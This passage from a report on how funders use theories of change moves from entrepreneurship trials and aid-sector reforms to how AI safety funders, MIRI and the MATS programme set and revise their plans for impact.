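Across all four trials, 34% of founders dropped their idea. The training raised the share from roughly 29% to 39%, and trained founders who dropped their idea did so about 2.7 weeks earlier. The effect in the first trial was too small to distinguish from chance, but the pooled result is strong.

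The training also affected how often founders made radical changes, meaning major changes to what they offered or to whom. After the first trial, Camuffo, Cordova and Gambardella reported in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* that trained founders made more of these changes, but that finding did not hold up in the later trials. In those, trained founders were 8.3 percentage points more likely to make exactly one radical change and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two. Camuffo and colleagues think a theory helped founders choose which change to make, so they didn't have to keep guessing.

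They count dropping an idea as a success because it frees the founder to do something better, although nobody can know whether the dropped ideas would have failed. The higher average revenue is some evidence that founders weren't just abandoning good businesses. But many firms earned nothing and one earned almost €1.5 million, so the average depends heavily on a few firms. Innovation Growth Lab's *Should I train entrepreneurs on how to make better decisions under uncertainty?*, which summarises experiments of this kind, calls the effect on new firms' average revenue unclear. It reports better results for businesses that already had revenues of about $50,000.

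In *Does a Theory-of-Value Add Value?*, Agarwal, Bacco and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 151 agricultural entrepreneurs in Tanzania to one of two courses. Both courses taught people to write down hypotheses and test them on customers, but only one taught them to work out a theory first. Comparing the two groups helps to separate the effect of the theory from the effect of the testing.

The teaching example was a business selling bottled gas to households that cook on charcoal. Participants in the theory course had to ask why people still used charcoal. Households might not know gas was cleaner, find it too expensive, or have nowhere to buy it. Each reason requires a different business, just as the police charity needs a different project depending on whether officers lack skill or fear their commanders.

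About the same share of each group dropped their projects, 9% with a theory and 10% without. But profits were about $1,500 higher in the theory group, a large sum in a country where the average income was around $1,100 a year. This figure leaves out four firms with exceptionally large sales, three of them in the theory group. The theory group also more often changed the core of the business and its day-to-day operations together.

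These results suggest that testing leads people to drop ideas, and that a theory is more useful for deciding what to do instead. This reading is tentative because only 15 of the Tanzanian entrepreneurs dropped anything. If it is right, a funder who asks for a theory but never asks whether anyone has tested it is leaving out the step that gets weak projects stopped.

### What carries over to grants

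Nobody was deciding whether to fund the founders in these trials based on their theories, so, unlike grant applicants, they had no reason to hide their doubts. The Swedish firms that wrote plans to attract money are closer to a charity in this respect, and they set their plans aside after writing them.

Giving up a bad idea saves a founder time and money, whereas a charity that gives up a funded project may have to return the grant and lay off the trainers. The people who would have gained from a better project have no say in the decision.

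Testing also takes longer for most charities. The electronics seller could count memory cards within weeks, but the police charity might need a year of station logbooks to see whether complaints had risen. It can test an early step sooner, as with the mock statements, but the effect on violence at home will take much longer to show.

The founders had volunteered for a course with an instructor who told them when their test didn't match their hypothesis. Even so, the training in Italy and London raised their use of the method by only about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5. In Tanzania, Agarwal and colleagues found that use of a theory rose during the course and faded in the months afterwards. Asking for a theory of change on an application form, without teaching or follow-up, would probably have less effect than these courses did.

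The basic sequence of stating a reason, testing it and then deciding should carry over. A funder could pay for that sequence directly. It might give the police charity a small grant to find out whether officers can take a statement, and promise that the charity can keep the money and will be welcome to apply again even if the answer ends the project. The charity would then have much less to lose by finding out.

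### Expecting the plan to change

Several funders and aid organisations have tried to make revision normal. Valters's 2015 paper, which followed a workshop at the British think tank ODI, gives four principles for doing so:

- Focus on the process of questioning assumptions, and treat the document as a record of it.
- Put learning first, and hold programmes to account for what they have learned and how they have adapted.
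- Let local people lead, including the staff closest to the work and the people it is meant to help.
- Use the theory as a compass, since nobody can draw a reliable map of how a society will change.

Field staff can keep a diary of problems and changes around them for managers to use when they review the plan. Nobody should delete old versions of the theory, as can happen with logframes, because they show what people used to believe and why they stopped.

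Valters describes some organisations that worked in this way. The Asia Foundation used Australian government money to hold regular sessions between 2012 and 2015, at which staff in several countries reviewed recent events and setbacks and then revised their theories. A British-funded programme to make state governments in Nigeria more accountable went through at least a dozen working versions of its logframe. Hivos, a Dutch development organisation, set up a learning group to spread the approach among its staff, and there were examples of people rethinking assumptions and improving programmes. These accounts describe how the organisations worked and have no comparison group, so they can't show that the people served were better off. DFID and The Asia Foundation also helped pay for the workshop and the paper.

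A funder's other requirements can undermine a flexible plan it has approved. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, DFID approved a programme to raise poor people's incomes without fixing the activities in advance. Staff could choose between, for instance, improving access to finance and reducing corruption, and could shift the balance as they learned. But an annual review found the approach difficult to carry out, partly because pressure to show value for money encouraged staff to spend on tasks they had already planned. Hivos had similar trouble with its own donors.

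The main objection to adaptive programmes is that they make failure hard to recognise. A team that misses its targets can always say it is adapting, and a dozen versions of a logframe might record lessons or excuses. There is some reason to be suspicious of repeated revisions, since founders in the business trials who were trained to test a theory were less likely to keep making radical changes. Keeping old versions helps only if someone at the funder reads them and asks what evidence led to each change.

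Accountability for learning has a similar weakness. The police charity could report a "lesson learned" every quarter as easily as it reports 200 trained officers. Valters worries that accountability for learning could become as narrow as the existing accountability rules, and warns that people too readily assume that more information leads to better decisions. On local leadership, he thinks consulting people makes a plan more realistic but doesn't always lead to a better programme. In its short statement of the principles, ODI hopes for "a small but productive space" for critical reflection, which seems about right given the evidence.

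### Asking for real social theory

Another reform would make the requirement stricter. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, already asks applicants for a theory of change. In a blog post, one of its staff complained that most such documents contain assumptions but no theory. Assuming that training will lead to literacy is just hoping for it. A theory would explain how adults learn to read and support that explanation with evidence from other places.

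The post uses the example of an adult literacy programme meant to raise incomes. Its designers need to know why adults would give up time to attend, how they learn, and whether local employers want more workers who can read. They should also ask whether having many newly literate workers would push wages down. A list of assumptions might include the same points, but it wouldn't help anyone predict the answers.

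Sometimes the theory suggests a better design. One television soap opera was meant to discourage violent extremism by making viewers dislike the villains and behave better as a result. But research in psychology suggested that people copy both the good and the bad behaviour they see, even when the bad characters might suffer for it. Its evaluators therefore proposed changing the story to show mostly behaviour worth copying.

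The other example is the farmer field school, which teaches better methods to some farmers in the expectation that they will pass them on to their neighbours. A 3ie review found gains for farmers who attended but no evidence of gains for their neighbours. The writer thinks an economist could have predicted this, because farmers who compete in the same market have little reason to share an advantage. That may be so, but it is easier to find a theory that fits a known result than to pick the right one beforehand, and the neighbours would also have gained nothing if the methods were too complicated for farmers to explain to each other.

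3ie accepts in its post that developing a theory of change is difficult and often needs several disciplines, and it wants programme teams to have access to that expertise. Few charities have an economist and a psychologist to consult, so unless the funder pays for the access, the requirement will favour organisations that already employ researchers. An article from HPRI, a homelessness research institute at the University of Southern California, similarly argues that treating randomised trials as the only test of a charity's value favours larger and more traditional organisations over smaller or more innovative ones.

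A strict rule might also just lead applicants to add citations without changing their plans. An applicant who has already settled on training courses can find a theory to support them, and can find it faster with a language model. The reviewer would have to ask which of the theory's predictions could turn out to be false.

### Asking for less on paper

A shorter application saves everyone time, and a funder may lose little information if nearly all applicants can write a good long document. The Swedish investor who wanted one page evidently thought he could do without the rest, though he is only one investor. But a short form may also give applicants less reason to think through their plans. If the police charity has to write only a paragraph about its courses, the trainer and the helpline manager may never find out that they disagree. A funder could still prompt that thinking by using the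 page for one hard question, such as which assumption is most likely to be wrong and how the applicant would find out. Shorter forms also take less work to complete, so the funder may have more applications to read.

Unrestricted grants go further by letting the organisation decide how to spend the money. The police charity could move its budget from courses to work with commanders without asking permission. This reduces the fear of revising a theory of change more than any of the other reforms, at least until the grant comes up for renewal. But a charity that is attached to its courses can still run them for years, with even less reason to explain why they should work. The funder also has to judge the whole organisation in advance, which is harder if the organisation has no track record.

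Some organisations prefer to start with a conversation. Peace Direct, which supports local peacebuilders, asks a partner what it does and why before anyone mentions a theory of change, because the jargon can put people off. Peace Direct and the partner then examine the work and the assumptions behind it together. In a conversation, the funder can object to a weak answer on the spot, but spending an hour with each of 200 applicants takes one person five weeks. Conversation also favours people who are charming, fluent in the funder's language or similar to the person asking the questions, and it may leave no written record to check later. The funder can reduce this last problem by writing up the discussion and sending it to the applicant to correct.

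Asking for less on paper in any of these ways could favour organisations the funder already knows. When a reviewer has less to read, she relies more on what she has heard elsewhere. The Swedish bankers who had no use for business plans looked instead at collateral, income and track record, which a young founder is least likely to have. On Freelancer.com, employers likewise gave more weight to reputation once cover letters had become less useful. A new charity from outside the funder's circle might do badly with a long form, but it can at least make its case there.

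A funder can set aside part of its budget for applicants its staff have never met, and start them with small grants to test one assumption. It still has to choose which of them to talk to first. A one-page answer about which assumption is most likely to fail is probably as good a basis for that choice as a polished theory of change, and it takes an unsuccessful applicant an afternoon to write.

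## What AI safety funders ask for

Most AI safety funders ask for very little on paper. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asked organisations to describe their "plan for impact" in one to three sentences in its *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, a form it has since replaced. Others in the field use "path to impact" or "theory of impact" to mean roughly what aid donors mean by a theory of change, with a lower risk of a catastrophe caused by AI as the intended result.

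### From charity start-ups to AI safety

Charity Entrepreneurship, an effective altruist organisation that trains people to start charities and foundations, teaches theories of change in its courses. In *Nailing the basics*, a post from July 2023, it compares a charity without a theory of change to a builder without a blueprint, and tells foundations to treat a clear theory as "table-stakes" for anyone they fund. It argues that an ineffective charity can keep operating for years, whereas a business with a bad idea soon runs out of money.

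The organisation, now known as AIM, takes its teaching fairly directly from aid. It has trainee researchers read part of Vogel's review for the British aid ministry. The model theory in the post is for a vaccination programme in India, where an evaluator can check whether each camp opened, whether parents received the promised incentive and how many children came back for boosters. Effective altruists then put a cost on the activities and a size or probability on each step, which turns the theory into the outline of a cost-effectiveness estimate.

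Another example in the post is closer to AI safety, where many grants pay for research. Charity Entrepreneurship describes a research group whose unwritten plan is to review the literature and publish insights that seem useful. Such a group could produce widely cited papers for years without helping anyone. One young charity improved on this in 2019 by listing what it wanted readers to do, such as moving money or starting projects. Charity Entrepreneurship thought even that theory skipped steps, because readers have to understand the research, value it and act on it.

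The post says that far fewer effective altruist organisations get such basics right than people would expect, and it includes Charity Entrepreneurship among those that don't. Charity Entrepreneurship's website had no theory of change until the day the post was published. In a comment below the post, one of its staff admitted that the organisation still hadn't written one for its grantmaking programme.

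Writing the missing document revealed a problem. The organisation was counting the money its new charities had raised as some of the evidence that they were doing well, which assumes that funders choose well. Noticing this made the staff more convinced that they needed the outside evaluations they had planned for 2024.

At least three AI safety funders were asking applicants about impact in similar terms by the month this post appeared, so they did not get the idea from it. The habit probably spread through people who moved between effective altruist organisations. A theory of change about AI is much harder to check than one about vaccines. Suppose a small institute wants money to write a paper proposing that AI companies report accidents to the government. For the paper to prevent a catastrophe, officials have to read it and adopt the idea, companies have to comply, and somebody has to spot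 a dangerous pattern in the reports in time. The institute can count its meetings with officials, but there is no way to measure how many catastrophes were prevented. AI safety funders may therefore have to rely on plausibility indefinitely, whereas Brest wanted funders to do so for only a few years.

### What the forms ask

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder in the field. Its requirements differ between its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research, issued as Open Philanthropy, and its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund made smaller grants until EA Funds, which ran it, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) came out of the same team, and a preview copy of its website includes *Our grantmaking process*. Manifund is a website where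 projects raise money from individual donors.

| Funder | Where the theory of change comes in | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | First of six published criteria. The first form should take an hour at most | Staff, who weigh the criteria "holistically" |
| Open Philanthropy, technical research | Staff may ask how a project connects to the funder's own concerns. The first application is 300 words | Staff, guided by a list of 21 research areas |
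| Long-Term Future Fund (closed) | A question on the form about the "path to impact" | One grantmaker, who investigated and gave a score, and sometimes colleagues |
| ARM Fund | A criterion, but not an essential one | Several grantmakers, whose average score must pass a threshold |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, earlier form | A "plan for impact" of up to 1,000 characters, with a longer attachment | Several recommenders, each using their own judgement |
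| Manifund | Whatever the project puts in its appeal | Individual donors |

None of these funders asks for a separate document with a diagram and a table of assumptions. The closest equivalent to an assumptions column is Coefficient Giving's criterion on project risks. The funder wants applicants to name the most important ways their project could fail or do harm, rather than every possible risk. At least as written, this criterion rewards the candour that aid applicants found dangerous.

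In the technical call, for which it expected to spend about $40 million, Open Philanthropy supplied much of the theory of change itself. It worried that AI systems of roughly human ability might develop goals that conflict with their developers', and that safety methods might fail once AI becomes far more capable than people. It listed the research it thought would help, with stars beside its favourite topics and daggers beside those that would face a high bar. Applicants with a starred topic had little left to explain about why their work mattered.

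ARM Fund is the most relaxed about the requirement. It is "most excited" by projects with a clear theory of change, but will still fund a project with a vaguer case if its grantmakers think it good enough. One reason it gives for taking such chances is that a grant can be worth making for what the funder learns from it. When its grantmakers worked for the Long-Term Future Fund, they funded Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, although other funders doubted that such public communication was useful. They wanted to find out whether it worked, and now consider the grant one of their better ones.

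ARM Fund may not have used that flexibility much under its own name. The AI Safety Research Fund, a small newcomer, wrote in 2025 that ARM Fund had not held a public grant round after several years of preparation. The newcomer was looking for donors at the time, so it had an interest in pointing out its rivals' failings. It rejects all formal impact assessments because it thinks funders mostly use the calculations as "post-hoc justification" for what they already felt. It plans to judge its grants as a group, by how much research they produce and how many other researchers build on that research. Charity Entrepreneurship would presumably object that this measures papers and citations but not whether anyone outside research does anything differently.

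### How much a short answer can do

According to the signalling model, a reviewer can learn almost nothing from three sentences about impact about which applicants have planned carefully. She can still use them to decide what to ask next. Coefficient Giving invites promising applicants to write a full proposal, which should take two to six hours. It then introduces those who pass that stage to a staff member who investigates the grant, and they can revise the proposal in discussion with that person. These discussions are more likely than the form to reveal a weak link in the theory of change.

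Applicants don't always know how much of their theory of change to include at the first stage. In July 2026, Deena Mousa, a programme officer at Coefficient Giving, announced another call with a 2,000-character limit. Someone replied to ask how much had to fit into that space and how much could wait until later.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Its recommenders must skim every application that passes an initial screening, but they don't have to evaluate each one fully. Zvi Mowshowitz, a recommender for the second time, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post* that he worked well beyond the required hours and still couldn't seriously investigate every application that looked exciting, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. For policy groups, he looked for people with a record of using connections to get things done, because he found it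 hard to tell otherwise what was effective. When recommenders have so little time, an applicant's plan for impact may matter less than a good reputation.

The fund's earlier form, unusually, asked applicants how confident they were that they would spend the money as planned, and suggested answers like "I'm 60% sure". This made it easy for applicants to admit doubt, but the question was only about the budget. An organisation could be 95% sure of hiring two researchers without having any idea whether their work would make AI safer.

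### After the grant

AI safety funders also ask for less once they have paid. The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires no reports and generally doesn't track what grantees do, although the body that sends the money may set its own terms. An organisation that wants another grant has to apply again, usually to different recommenders. On the earlier form, it could copy the long attachment from its last application and update what had changed.

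This spares grantees the heavy reporting that South African NGOs complained about. It also means that people who believed a theory may never learn that it was wrong. If no official takes an interest in the institute's paper on accident reporting, the next recommenders will find out only if they ask or the institute tells them.

Coefficient Giving has more continuity between grants. It typically funds a project for one or two years at first and considers renewal once it has more evidence of success. It tells former grantees to contact the person who investigated their last grant, who should remember what the project was supposed to achieve. Whether anyone revisits the original theory of change then depends on that investigator.

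### The urge to promise too much

A short question about impact can still distort the answer. In *Grant applications and grand narratives* (2023), a writer named Elizabeth, who had applied to three funders, describes answering the question "What impact will [your project] have on the world?" on application forms. One of her projects was to test vegans in the effective altruism community for nutrition problems. She thought it was a good project, but next to that question it looked "small and sad", and she felt an urge to make things up.

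While applying to review research on stimulants, she found herself adding a plan to develop a way for people to test their own medication. She didn't want to do that work and removed the plan before sending the form. Nobody had asked her to add it, but this was the same pull towards a donor's goals that The Asia Foundation's staff described.

Elizabeth suggested letting applicants stop at an intermediate goal, such as making AI safety researchers more productive, without having to justify it in terms of human survival. She had once done this successfully, but felt comfortable only because she knew how the judges thought and the funder had promised to ask if it had questions. An equally good applicant without that knowledge might have padded the answer or given up.

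A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund replied in the comments, speaking only for himself. He thought most applicants read the question as asking what they expected to happen, and said their answers generally didn't sound like grand narratives. He was more worried that the form might put off people who do useful work for other reasons, and thought funders should approach them directly or publish narrower calls. He was well placed to judge the answers he received but, as he partly acknowledged, he couldn't see the people who never applied.

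Another commenter, whose career had depended mostly on US government grants, defended the question. Those grants didn't ask applicants to explain how their work would lead to results, he wrote, so applicants competed on how well they knew the agency and its likely reviewers. He argued that removing the theory of change would make insider knowledge more valuable.

### Complaints about informal judgement

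The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, closed in 2025 after the main AI safety funders turned it down. *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* quotes the group's director complaining that he did not know "what criteria or measurement system they're using". The rejections were polite and short. Open Philanthropy praised the group's policy ideas but doubted its political skills and lobbying record, and gave no scores or benchmarks. The director argued that if he had known from the start what results the funders expected, he might have changed the group's work or declined the money.

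He wanted AI safety funders to adopt scoring sheets like those he had used to judge bids for homelessness services in an earlier job. A housing project there could earn up to three points for getting its clients health insurance and up to eight for providing the homes it had promised, and everyone could see the results. Grantmakers could still overrule the total, but they would have to write down why.

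One grantmaker who replied to him feared that advocates would chase the points, for instance by booking hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said that no working fund had formal criteria, and that his own fund deliberately employed people with different principles. Another grantmaker had once favoured estimating how much each grant reduced the chance of catastrophe, but came to think such estimates were too hard to get right.

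The director obviously had an interest in the matter, and these funders do have written criteria. Coefficient Giving publishes six, and ARM Fund also has a list. But neither list shows how much each criterion counts, and unsuccessful applicants seldom find out where they fell short. Coefficient Giving gives no feedback on most first-stage applications, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives none to anyone it doesn't recommend. If a reviewer rejects the institute's paper because she thinks companies would ignore a reporting rule, the institute probably won't find out, even though knowing would help it.

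Scoring sheets might not make the decisions much more consistent. British research councils use scores, and Yusuf found that their reviewers agreed only weakly. A published score for theories of change would also recreate the problem seen in aid, where applicants write whatever earns points. Explaining each rejection in a sentence or two would avoid that, but these funders say they don't have the staff time. In October 2024 Coefficient Giving received so many applications for its governance call that it raised the bar for inviting people to the next stage.

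### Who should write the theory

A second complaint is that the funders have no strategy to judge proposals against. Someone developing a course for AI safety grantmakers reached this view after talking to staff at major funders. Applicants therefore have to work out what the field needs, design a project to meet that need and show that they can run it, and few people are good at all three. The proposed remedy is for funders to hire strategists, publish finished project plans and then look for people to carry them out. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, already works a little like this. It pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes and helps to find someone to lead the work, who need not be the person who proposed it.

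A handful of conversations is weak evidence of what funders have on file. The 2025 technical call is a partial counterexample, since it explained what worried Open Philanthropy and which research might help. But Open Philanthropy conceded that it had chosen areas its evaluators knew, which were not necessarily the most important ones. Charity Entrepreneurship had made a similar case in 2023, when it urged foundations to write their own theories of change.

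Funders are moving toward finding projects themselves. Coefficient Giving says in *Apply for Funding* that it finds most of its giving opportunities through its own research. When it closed the governance call, it said it would put more staff time into looking for important gaps and filling them. This approach spares applicants from having to write a theory to please the funder, but it also makes a mistake in the funder's theory more harmful, because every project built on that theory will share the mistake.

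### Sorting organisations by theory of change

*'GiveWell for AI Safety'* shows how much a donor can learn from theories of change alone. GiveWell is a charity evaluator that publishes detailed estimates of what donations achieve, and the writer spent about 20 hours exploring whether Manifund could do something similar for AI safety. The writer grouped more than 50 organisations by how they hoped to reduce risk, because dividing them into technical and policy groups didn't seem natural. Some try to ensure that companies build or release AI only when it is safe, whether by testing models or by campaigning for rules. Others develop the techniques that would make AI safe.

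The writer then looked for non-profits of the second kind whose work might apply to AI far more capable than people, and found 13, six of which were publicly seeking donations. The method could not narrow the list further, and the writer was "pretty unsure" how to rank the six.

The theories had shown what each group was trying to do, which was enough to sort the groups. Ranking them would have required evidence about how likely each theory was to work and how well each team was carrying it out. Manifund didn't have the resources to investigate every organisation, and donors often had only the organisation's own appeal to go on. Many donors also worried that a project the big funders had passed over probably had something wrong with it. One funder's private judgement, which may never have been explained to the applicant, can therefore put off other donors. Among other remedies, the writer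 suggested that Manifund publish experts' comments and invite other funders to share their criteria.

### Agreeing with the reviewer

An aid charity that fills in a logframe may have to report against it for years, even if it no longer makes sense. AI safety grantees mostly avoid this. They have little to fill in and few reports to write, so they have less reason to keep up a plan on paper that differs from their actual work. But when funders decide by personal judgement, applicants have more reason to worry about what those funders believe.

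In its governance call, Coefficient Giving told applicants that being familiar with the thinking behind its AI grants would probably improve their chances, but that it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that the outcome of each round varies with who reviews it. Bringing in new recommenders each year gives an unpopular idea another chance and makes it harder for applicants to write for one person's tastes.

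Mowshowitz thinks that having to keep justifying work to funders distorts the work, and he recommends unconditional grants to people who have already done good work. He writes from experience, since anonymous donors fund him this way, but his advice would do little for newcomers without a track record.

Nobody has measured how often AI safety applicants adjust their views to suit a funder. Suppose the institute's staff think the likeliest disasters will come from unreliable AI in hospitals and power grids, but they know the reviewer worries about AI escaping human control. They might add a sentence about loss of control to the application and still write the paper they had planned, as aid organisations did with "state-society relations". Or they might write a different paper. Their theory of change would then guide their work, but it would be the reviewer's theory, and the field would have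 one fewer group looking for dangers she had missed.

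## What AI safety organisations do with their theories of change

AI safety funders ask for so little in writing that a successful application may not show whether the organisation has a fuller plan or whether anyone uses it. An outsider can look for five signs of a working plan, meaning one that staff consult and revise when deciding what to do.

| Sign | Public evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
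| The plan came before the work | A dated plan older than the project | The organisation may have settled on the project before writing anything |
| Staff can state it | Talks and forum comments in which junior staff give the same reasons as the director | Staff may have memorised a slogan |
| It changes between funding rounds | Old and new versions, with reasons for the difference, from a time when no application was due | The organisation may be following a fashion |
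| It has stopped a project | An announcement that names the assumption that failed | The money may have run out first |
| Every funder sees the same version | Applications to different funders, compared with the website | Most applications are private, so the ones on view may not be typical |

Stopping a project is the most convincing of these signs, as it is in a grant application, but only if the organisation names the assumption that failed. If the institute that wants AI companies to report accidents just stopped mentioning its paper, readers would learn nothing. An organisation that shows none of these signs may still have a good plan that works well in private.

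No well-known study has interviewed AI safety organisations about their plans as Bromley and colleagues interviewed Bay Area charities. The public evidence comes mostly from a forum discussion, organisations' own accounts, and data from one training programme. None of it shows what share of plans go unused, so there is no figure to compare with the 30% of strategic plans that went unused among the Bay Area charities.

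### What researchers said in 2020

In *Do research organisations make theory of change diagrams?*, Michael Aird (2020) asked this question on the EA Forum, a website where effective altruists discuss their work. He knew of only two research organisations that had published such a diagram. By December he had found six, counting some looser examples, but he hadn't searched systematically.

One of the original two was Convergence Analysis, a group concerned with humanity's long-term future, where Aird had worked until recently. He had helped to make its diagram, which had no arrows between activities and outcomes, partly because there were so many connections that arrows would have cluttered it. Without them, a reader can see what Convergence did and what it hoped for, but not which activities were meant to lead to which outcomes, and so can't pick out a link to disagree with. Aird still thought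 that making the diagram had helped the group find ways to measure its progress.

The clearest example of a theory of change affecting an organisation's work came from the Happier Lives Institute, which isn't an AI safety group. It wanted other organisations to start using measures of how satisfied people say they are with their lives. The institute's Michael Plant described writing the theory as a painful process of bringing out assumptions and talking them through. Staff then surveyed some of the people they hoped to persuade, asking what worried them about the measures and what new information would make them more likely to use them. The institute based its research agenda on the replies. This is Plant's own account, but in it the theory came before the choice of research questions and led staff to run the survey.

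Lukas Gloor, who had worked at a small research organisation, was more sceptical. When somebody asked him to help write a theory of change, his reaction was "Who is this for?" He felt he was writing down things that were already second nature to his colleagues, and he found the result too simple to be useful. He thought a small group should hire people who were good at setting priorities, then have one person write up thoughts for the others to argue about. He agreed with Aird that formal documents probably become more useful as an organisation grows.

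Yet Gloor had once written something close to a theory of change for the Effective Altruism Foundation. He listed things the foundation could build up, such as money, influence and contacts, and scored each by how useful it would be if different kinds of work turned out to matter most. This helped him see what he disliked about the foundation's strategy for 2015 and 2016. Little changed at first, but he said that major changes in 2017 strongly reflected his sketch. He never published the document, because it was unpolished and he worried that outsiders would think the foundation saw people as mere instruments.

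Max Daniel, another researcher, thought that nearly every organisation should plan explicitly and usually publish the plan. Leaders at effective altruist research organisations tended to disagree, because they felt they had already thought about strategy as they went along and that a formal exercise wasn't worth the time. The disagreement was sometimes large enough to decide which job he took. He treated their resistance as some evidence that he was wrong, but he had also seen managers try to evaluate a programme after several years with no record of how participants had been doing at the start.

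Daniel wanted leaders to publish their plans mainly because it would make them think harder. He expected the objection that they would write whatever was easiest to defend, but thought organisations could largely avoid this. Aird quoted a different worry from the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who said that a person's best written version of a theory can be dumber than the sense that guides them. It may then be better to follow that sense, but doing so decouples the written version from how the person makes decisions and misleads anyone who reads it, even if nobody meant to impress a funder.

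One commenter, mostly describing people outside effective altruism, gave a less flattering explanation. Researchers who have spent years on a subject may not want to discover that it has no clear path to a useful result. The commenter compared their organisations to a cartoon character who has run off a cliff and is afraid to look down. Someone who pointed out the problem in private could lose standing with colleagues, and if they did so in public, the organisation could lose its funding.

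Matt Lerner worked on a project with one of the ten largest American foundations, where senior managers wanted everything in a logic model. Small models helped busy programme officers see quickly how a grant might work. But he also saw pages filled with tiny boxes, and suspected that staff were drawing them only because managers required it. He still liked logic models after the project, but suggested limiting them to about twenty boxes.

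The participants chose to join this discussion, so their views may not be typical, and few worked mainly on AI. But most described places where they had worked, and they disagreed with each other freely. Their accounts suggest that AI safety organisations may lack a written theory of change because they don't see the need for one, which is a different problem from having one and ignoring it.

### MIRI changes its plan

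The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published dated accounts of several changes of direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about AI smarter than humans as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and in about 2003 MIRI made its first change of direction and began working on how to make such AI safe.

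The more recent changes are easier to check against what MIRI did. The table draws on MIRI's January 2024 strategy update (MIRI 2024) and its end-of-year update from the same year.

| Period | Stated path to safety | What MIRI did |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | Solve the technical problem of making smarter-than-human AI safe | Ran new research programmes that relied heavily on engineering |
| 2021–2022 | None that it had much hope in | Looked for a better plan, supported research on a smaller scale and debated with others in the field |
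| 2023–2024 | Get major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI | Hired for new teams in communications and technical governance, and did much less of the earlier research |

In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, wrote that the research begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. MIRI had no plan to replace it, and spent at least $5.4 million a year in 2021 and 2022 while looking for one, although some of that money paid for the research that continued.

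MIRI turned to policy work after two of its beliefs changed. It became even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because some of its staff found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected. It had also thought an international agreement was too difficult to be the more promising option, but after Yudkowsky's interview in February 2023 and his Time magazine article in March, the public and policymakers took the danger more seriously than MIRI had predicted. MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

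The hiring came after the new strategy, but the interview and the article came before it, so MIRI was partly building on earlier success. At least one person at MIRI disagreed with the choice. Their note to the strategy update argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that technical arguments aimed at government advisers and AI companies would do more good than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. The detail of this objection suggests that staff understood the plan.

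MIRI had little need to please funders when it changed its strategy. It hadn't run a formal fundraiser since 2019 because of large donations in 2020 and 2021, and at the end of 2024 it expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. The new strategy put future donations at risk, because MIRI didn't know how many donors to its research would also fund policy work. But MIRI thought the strategy might also attract donors more easily, since the case for it was simpler.

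MIRI's staffing visibly changed before its output did. One reader complained that the end-of-year update gave barely any details of what MIRI had done in 2024. A member of the communications team replied that much of the year had gone into hiring, moving to a larger office and preparing longer projects. A member of the same team, commenting on a post by a forum user called Roko, also said that changing direction was a large part of why 2024 had looked quiet. One of the longer projects was a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025.

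These signs suggest that MIRI had a working plan, at least in the sense that it stopped a research programme for a stated reason while it wasn't raising money. But most of the evidence is MIRI's own account, and its new chief executive had reason to make the history look orderly. The evidence also doesn't show whether donors heard the same reasons in private. MIRI is unusual in its savings and its willingness to announce failure, so it isn't representative of the field.

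### The MATS research plan

MATS is a training programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. Halfway through the main research period, each trainee has to write a research plan that describes a danger from AI, a theory of change for reducing it, and a project to carry out that theory. In its review of the summer 2023 programme, MATS said it set this requirement to teach trainees to think strategically, to help it decide whom to keep for a further four months, and to make trainees' next grant applications easier to write.

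By that point most trainees had been working on a project for weeks. About a quarter had complete control over their research that summer, another quarter had picked from a list or accepted an assignment, and the rest were somewhere in between. The exercise may be good practice, but it required some trainees to justify somebody else's idea after the fact, by explaining why it would reduce the danger.

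Some trainees neglected the plan because they already had funding or didn't want to stay on, and some mentors encouraged trainees to prioritise their research over it. MATS doesn't say how many did this, but it is the most direct evidence in AI safety that people put less effort into a theory of change when no money depends on it. These trainees may still have had a theory. A trainee who talks to a mentor every week may have already discussed why the project matters, and may reasonably prefer to finish an experiment.

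For the following winter, MATS designed the research plan around the application form of the Long-Term Future Fund, which many trainees were going to fill in next. It also held workshops on applying for grants and on theories of change, including one led by Michael Aird. At the start of the programme, 69% of trainees lacked confidence in their ability to write a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident. Of the 42 who applied to the fund to continue their work, 30 succeeded. This preparation was useful to trainees, but it makes the plan harder to interpret, because a trainee who worked hard on the theory of change may have been learning to think about impact or learning what a particular funder wanted to read.

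MATS's reviews of the two programmes do not report how useful trainees found the plan. The closest figures are trainees' ratings of their own progress, which also reflect everything else in the programme. In summer 2023, trainees gave an average of 5.9 out of 10 for how much they had improved at developing a theory of change, compared with 7.2 for technical skills and 6.9 for steering their research. In winter they rated themselves before and after, and theories of change again improved least:

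| Skill | Average change on a 10-point scale |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of other groups' research | +1.93 |
| Technical skill | +1.53 |
| Research judgement | +1.35 |
| Theory of change | +1.25 |

Some of the comments were more encouraging than the averages. One trainee had become "more critical about thinking if what I'm doing fixes anything", and another had started with research agendas that were too grand and become more realistic.

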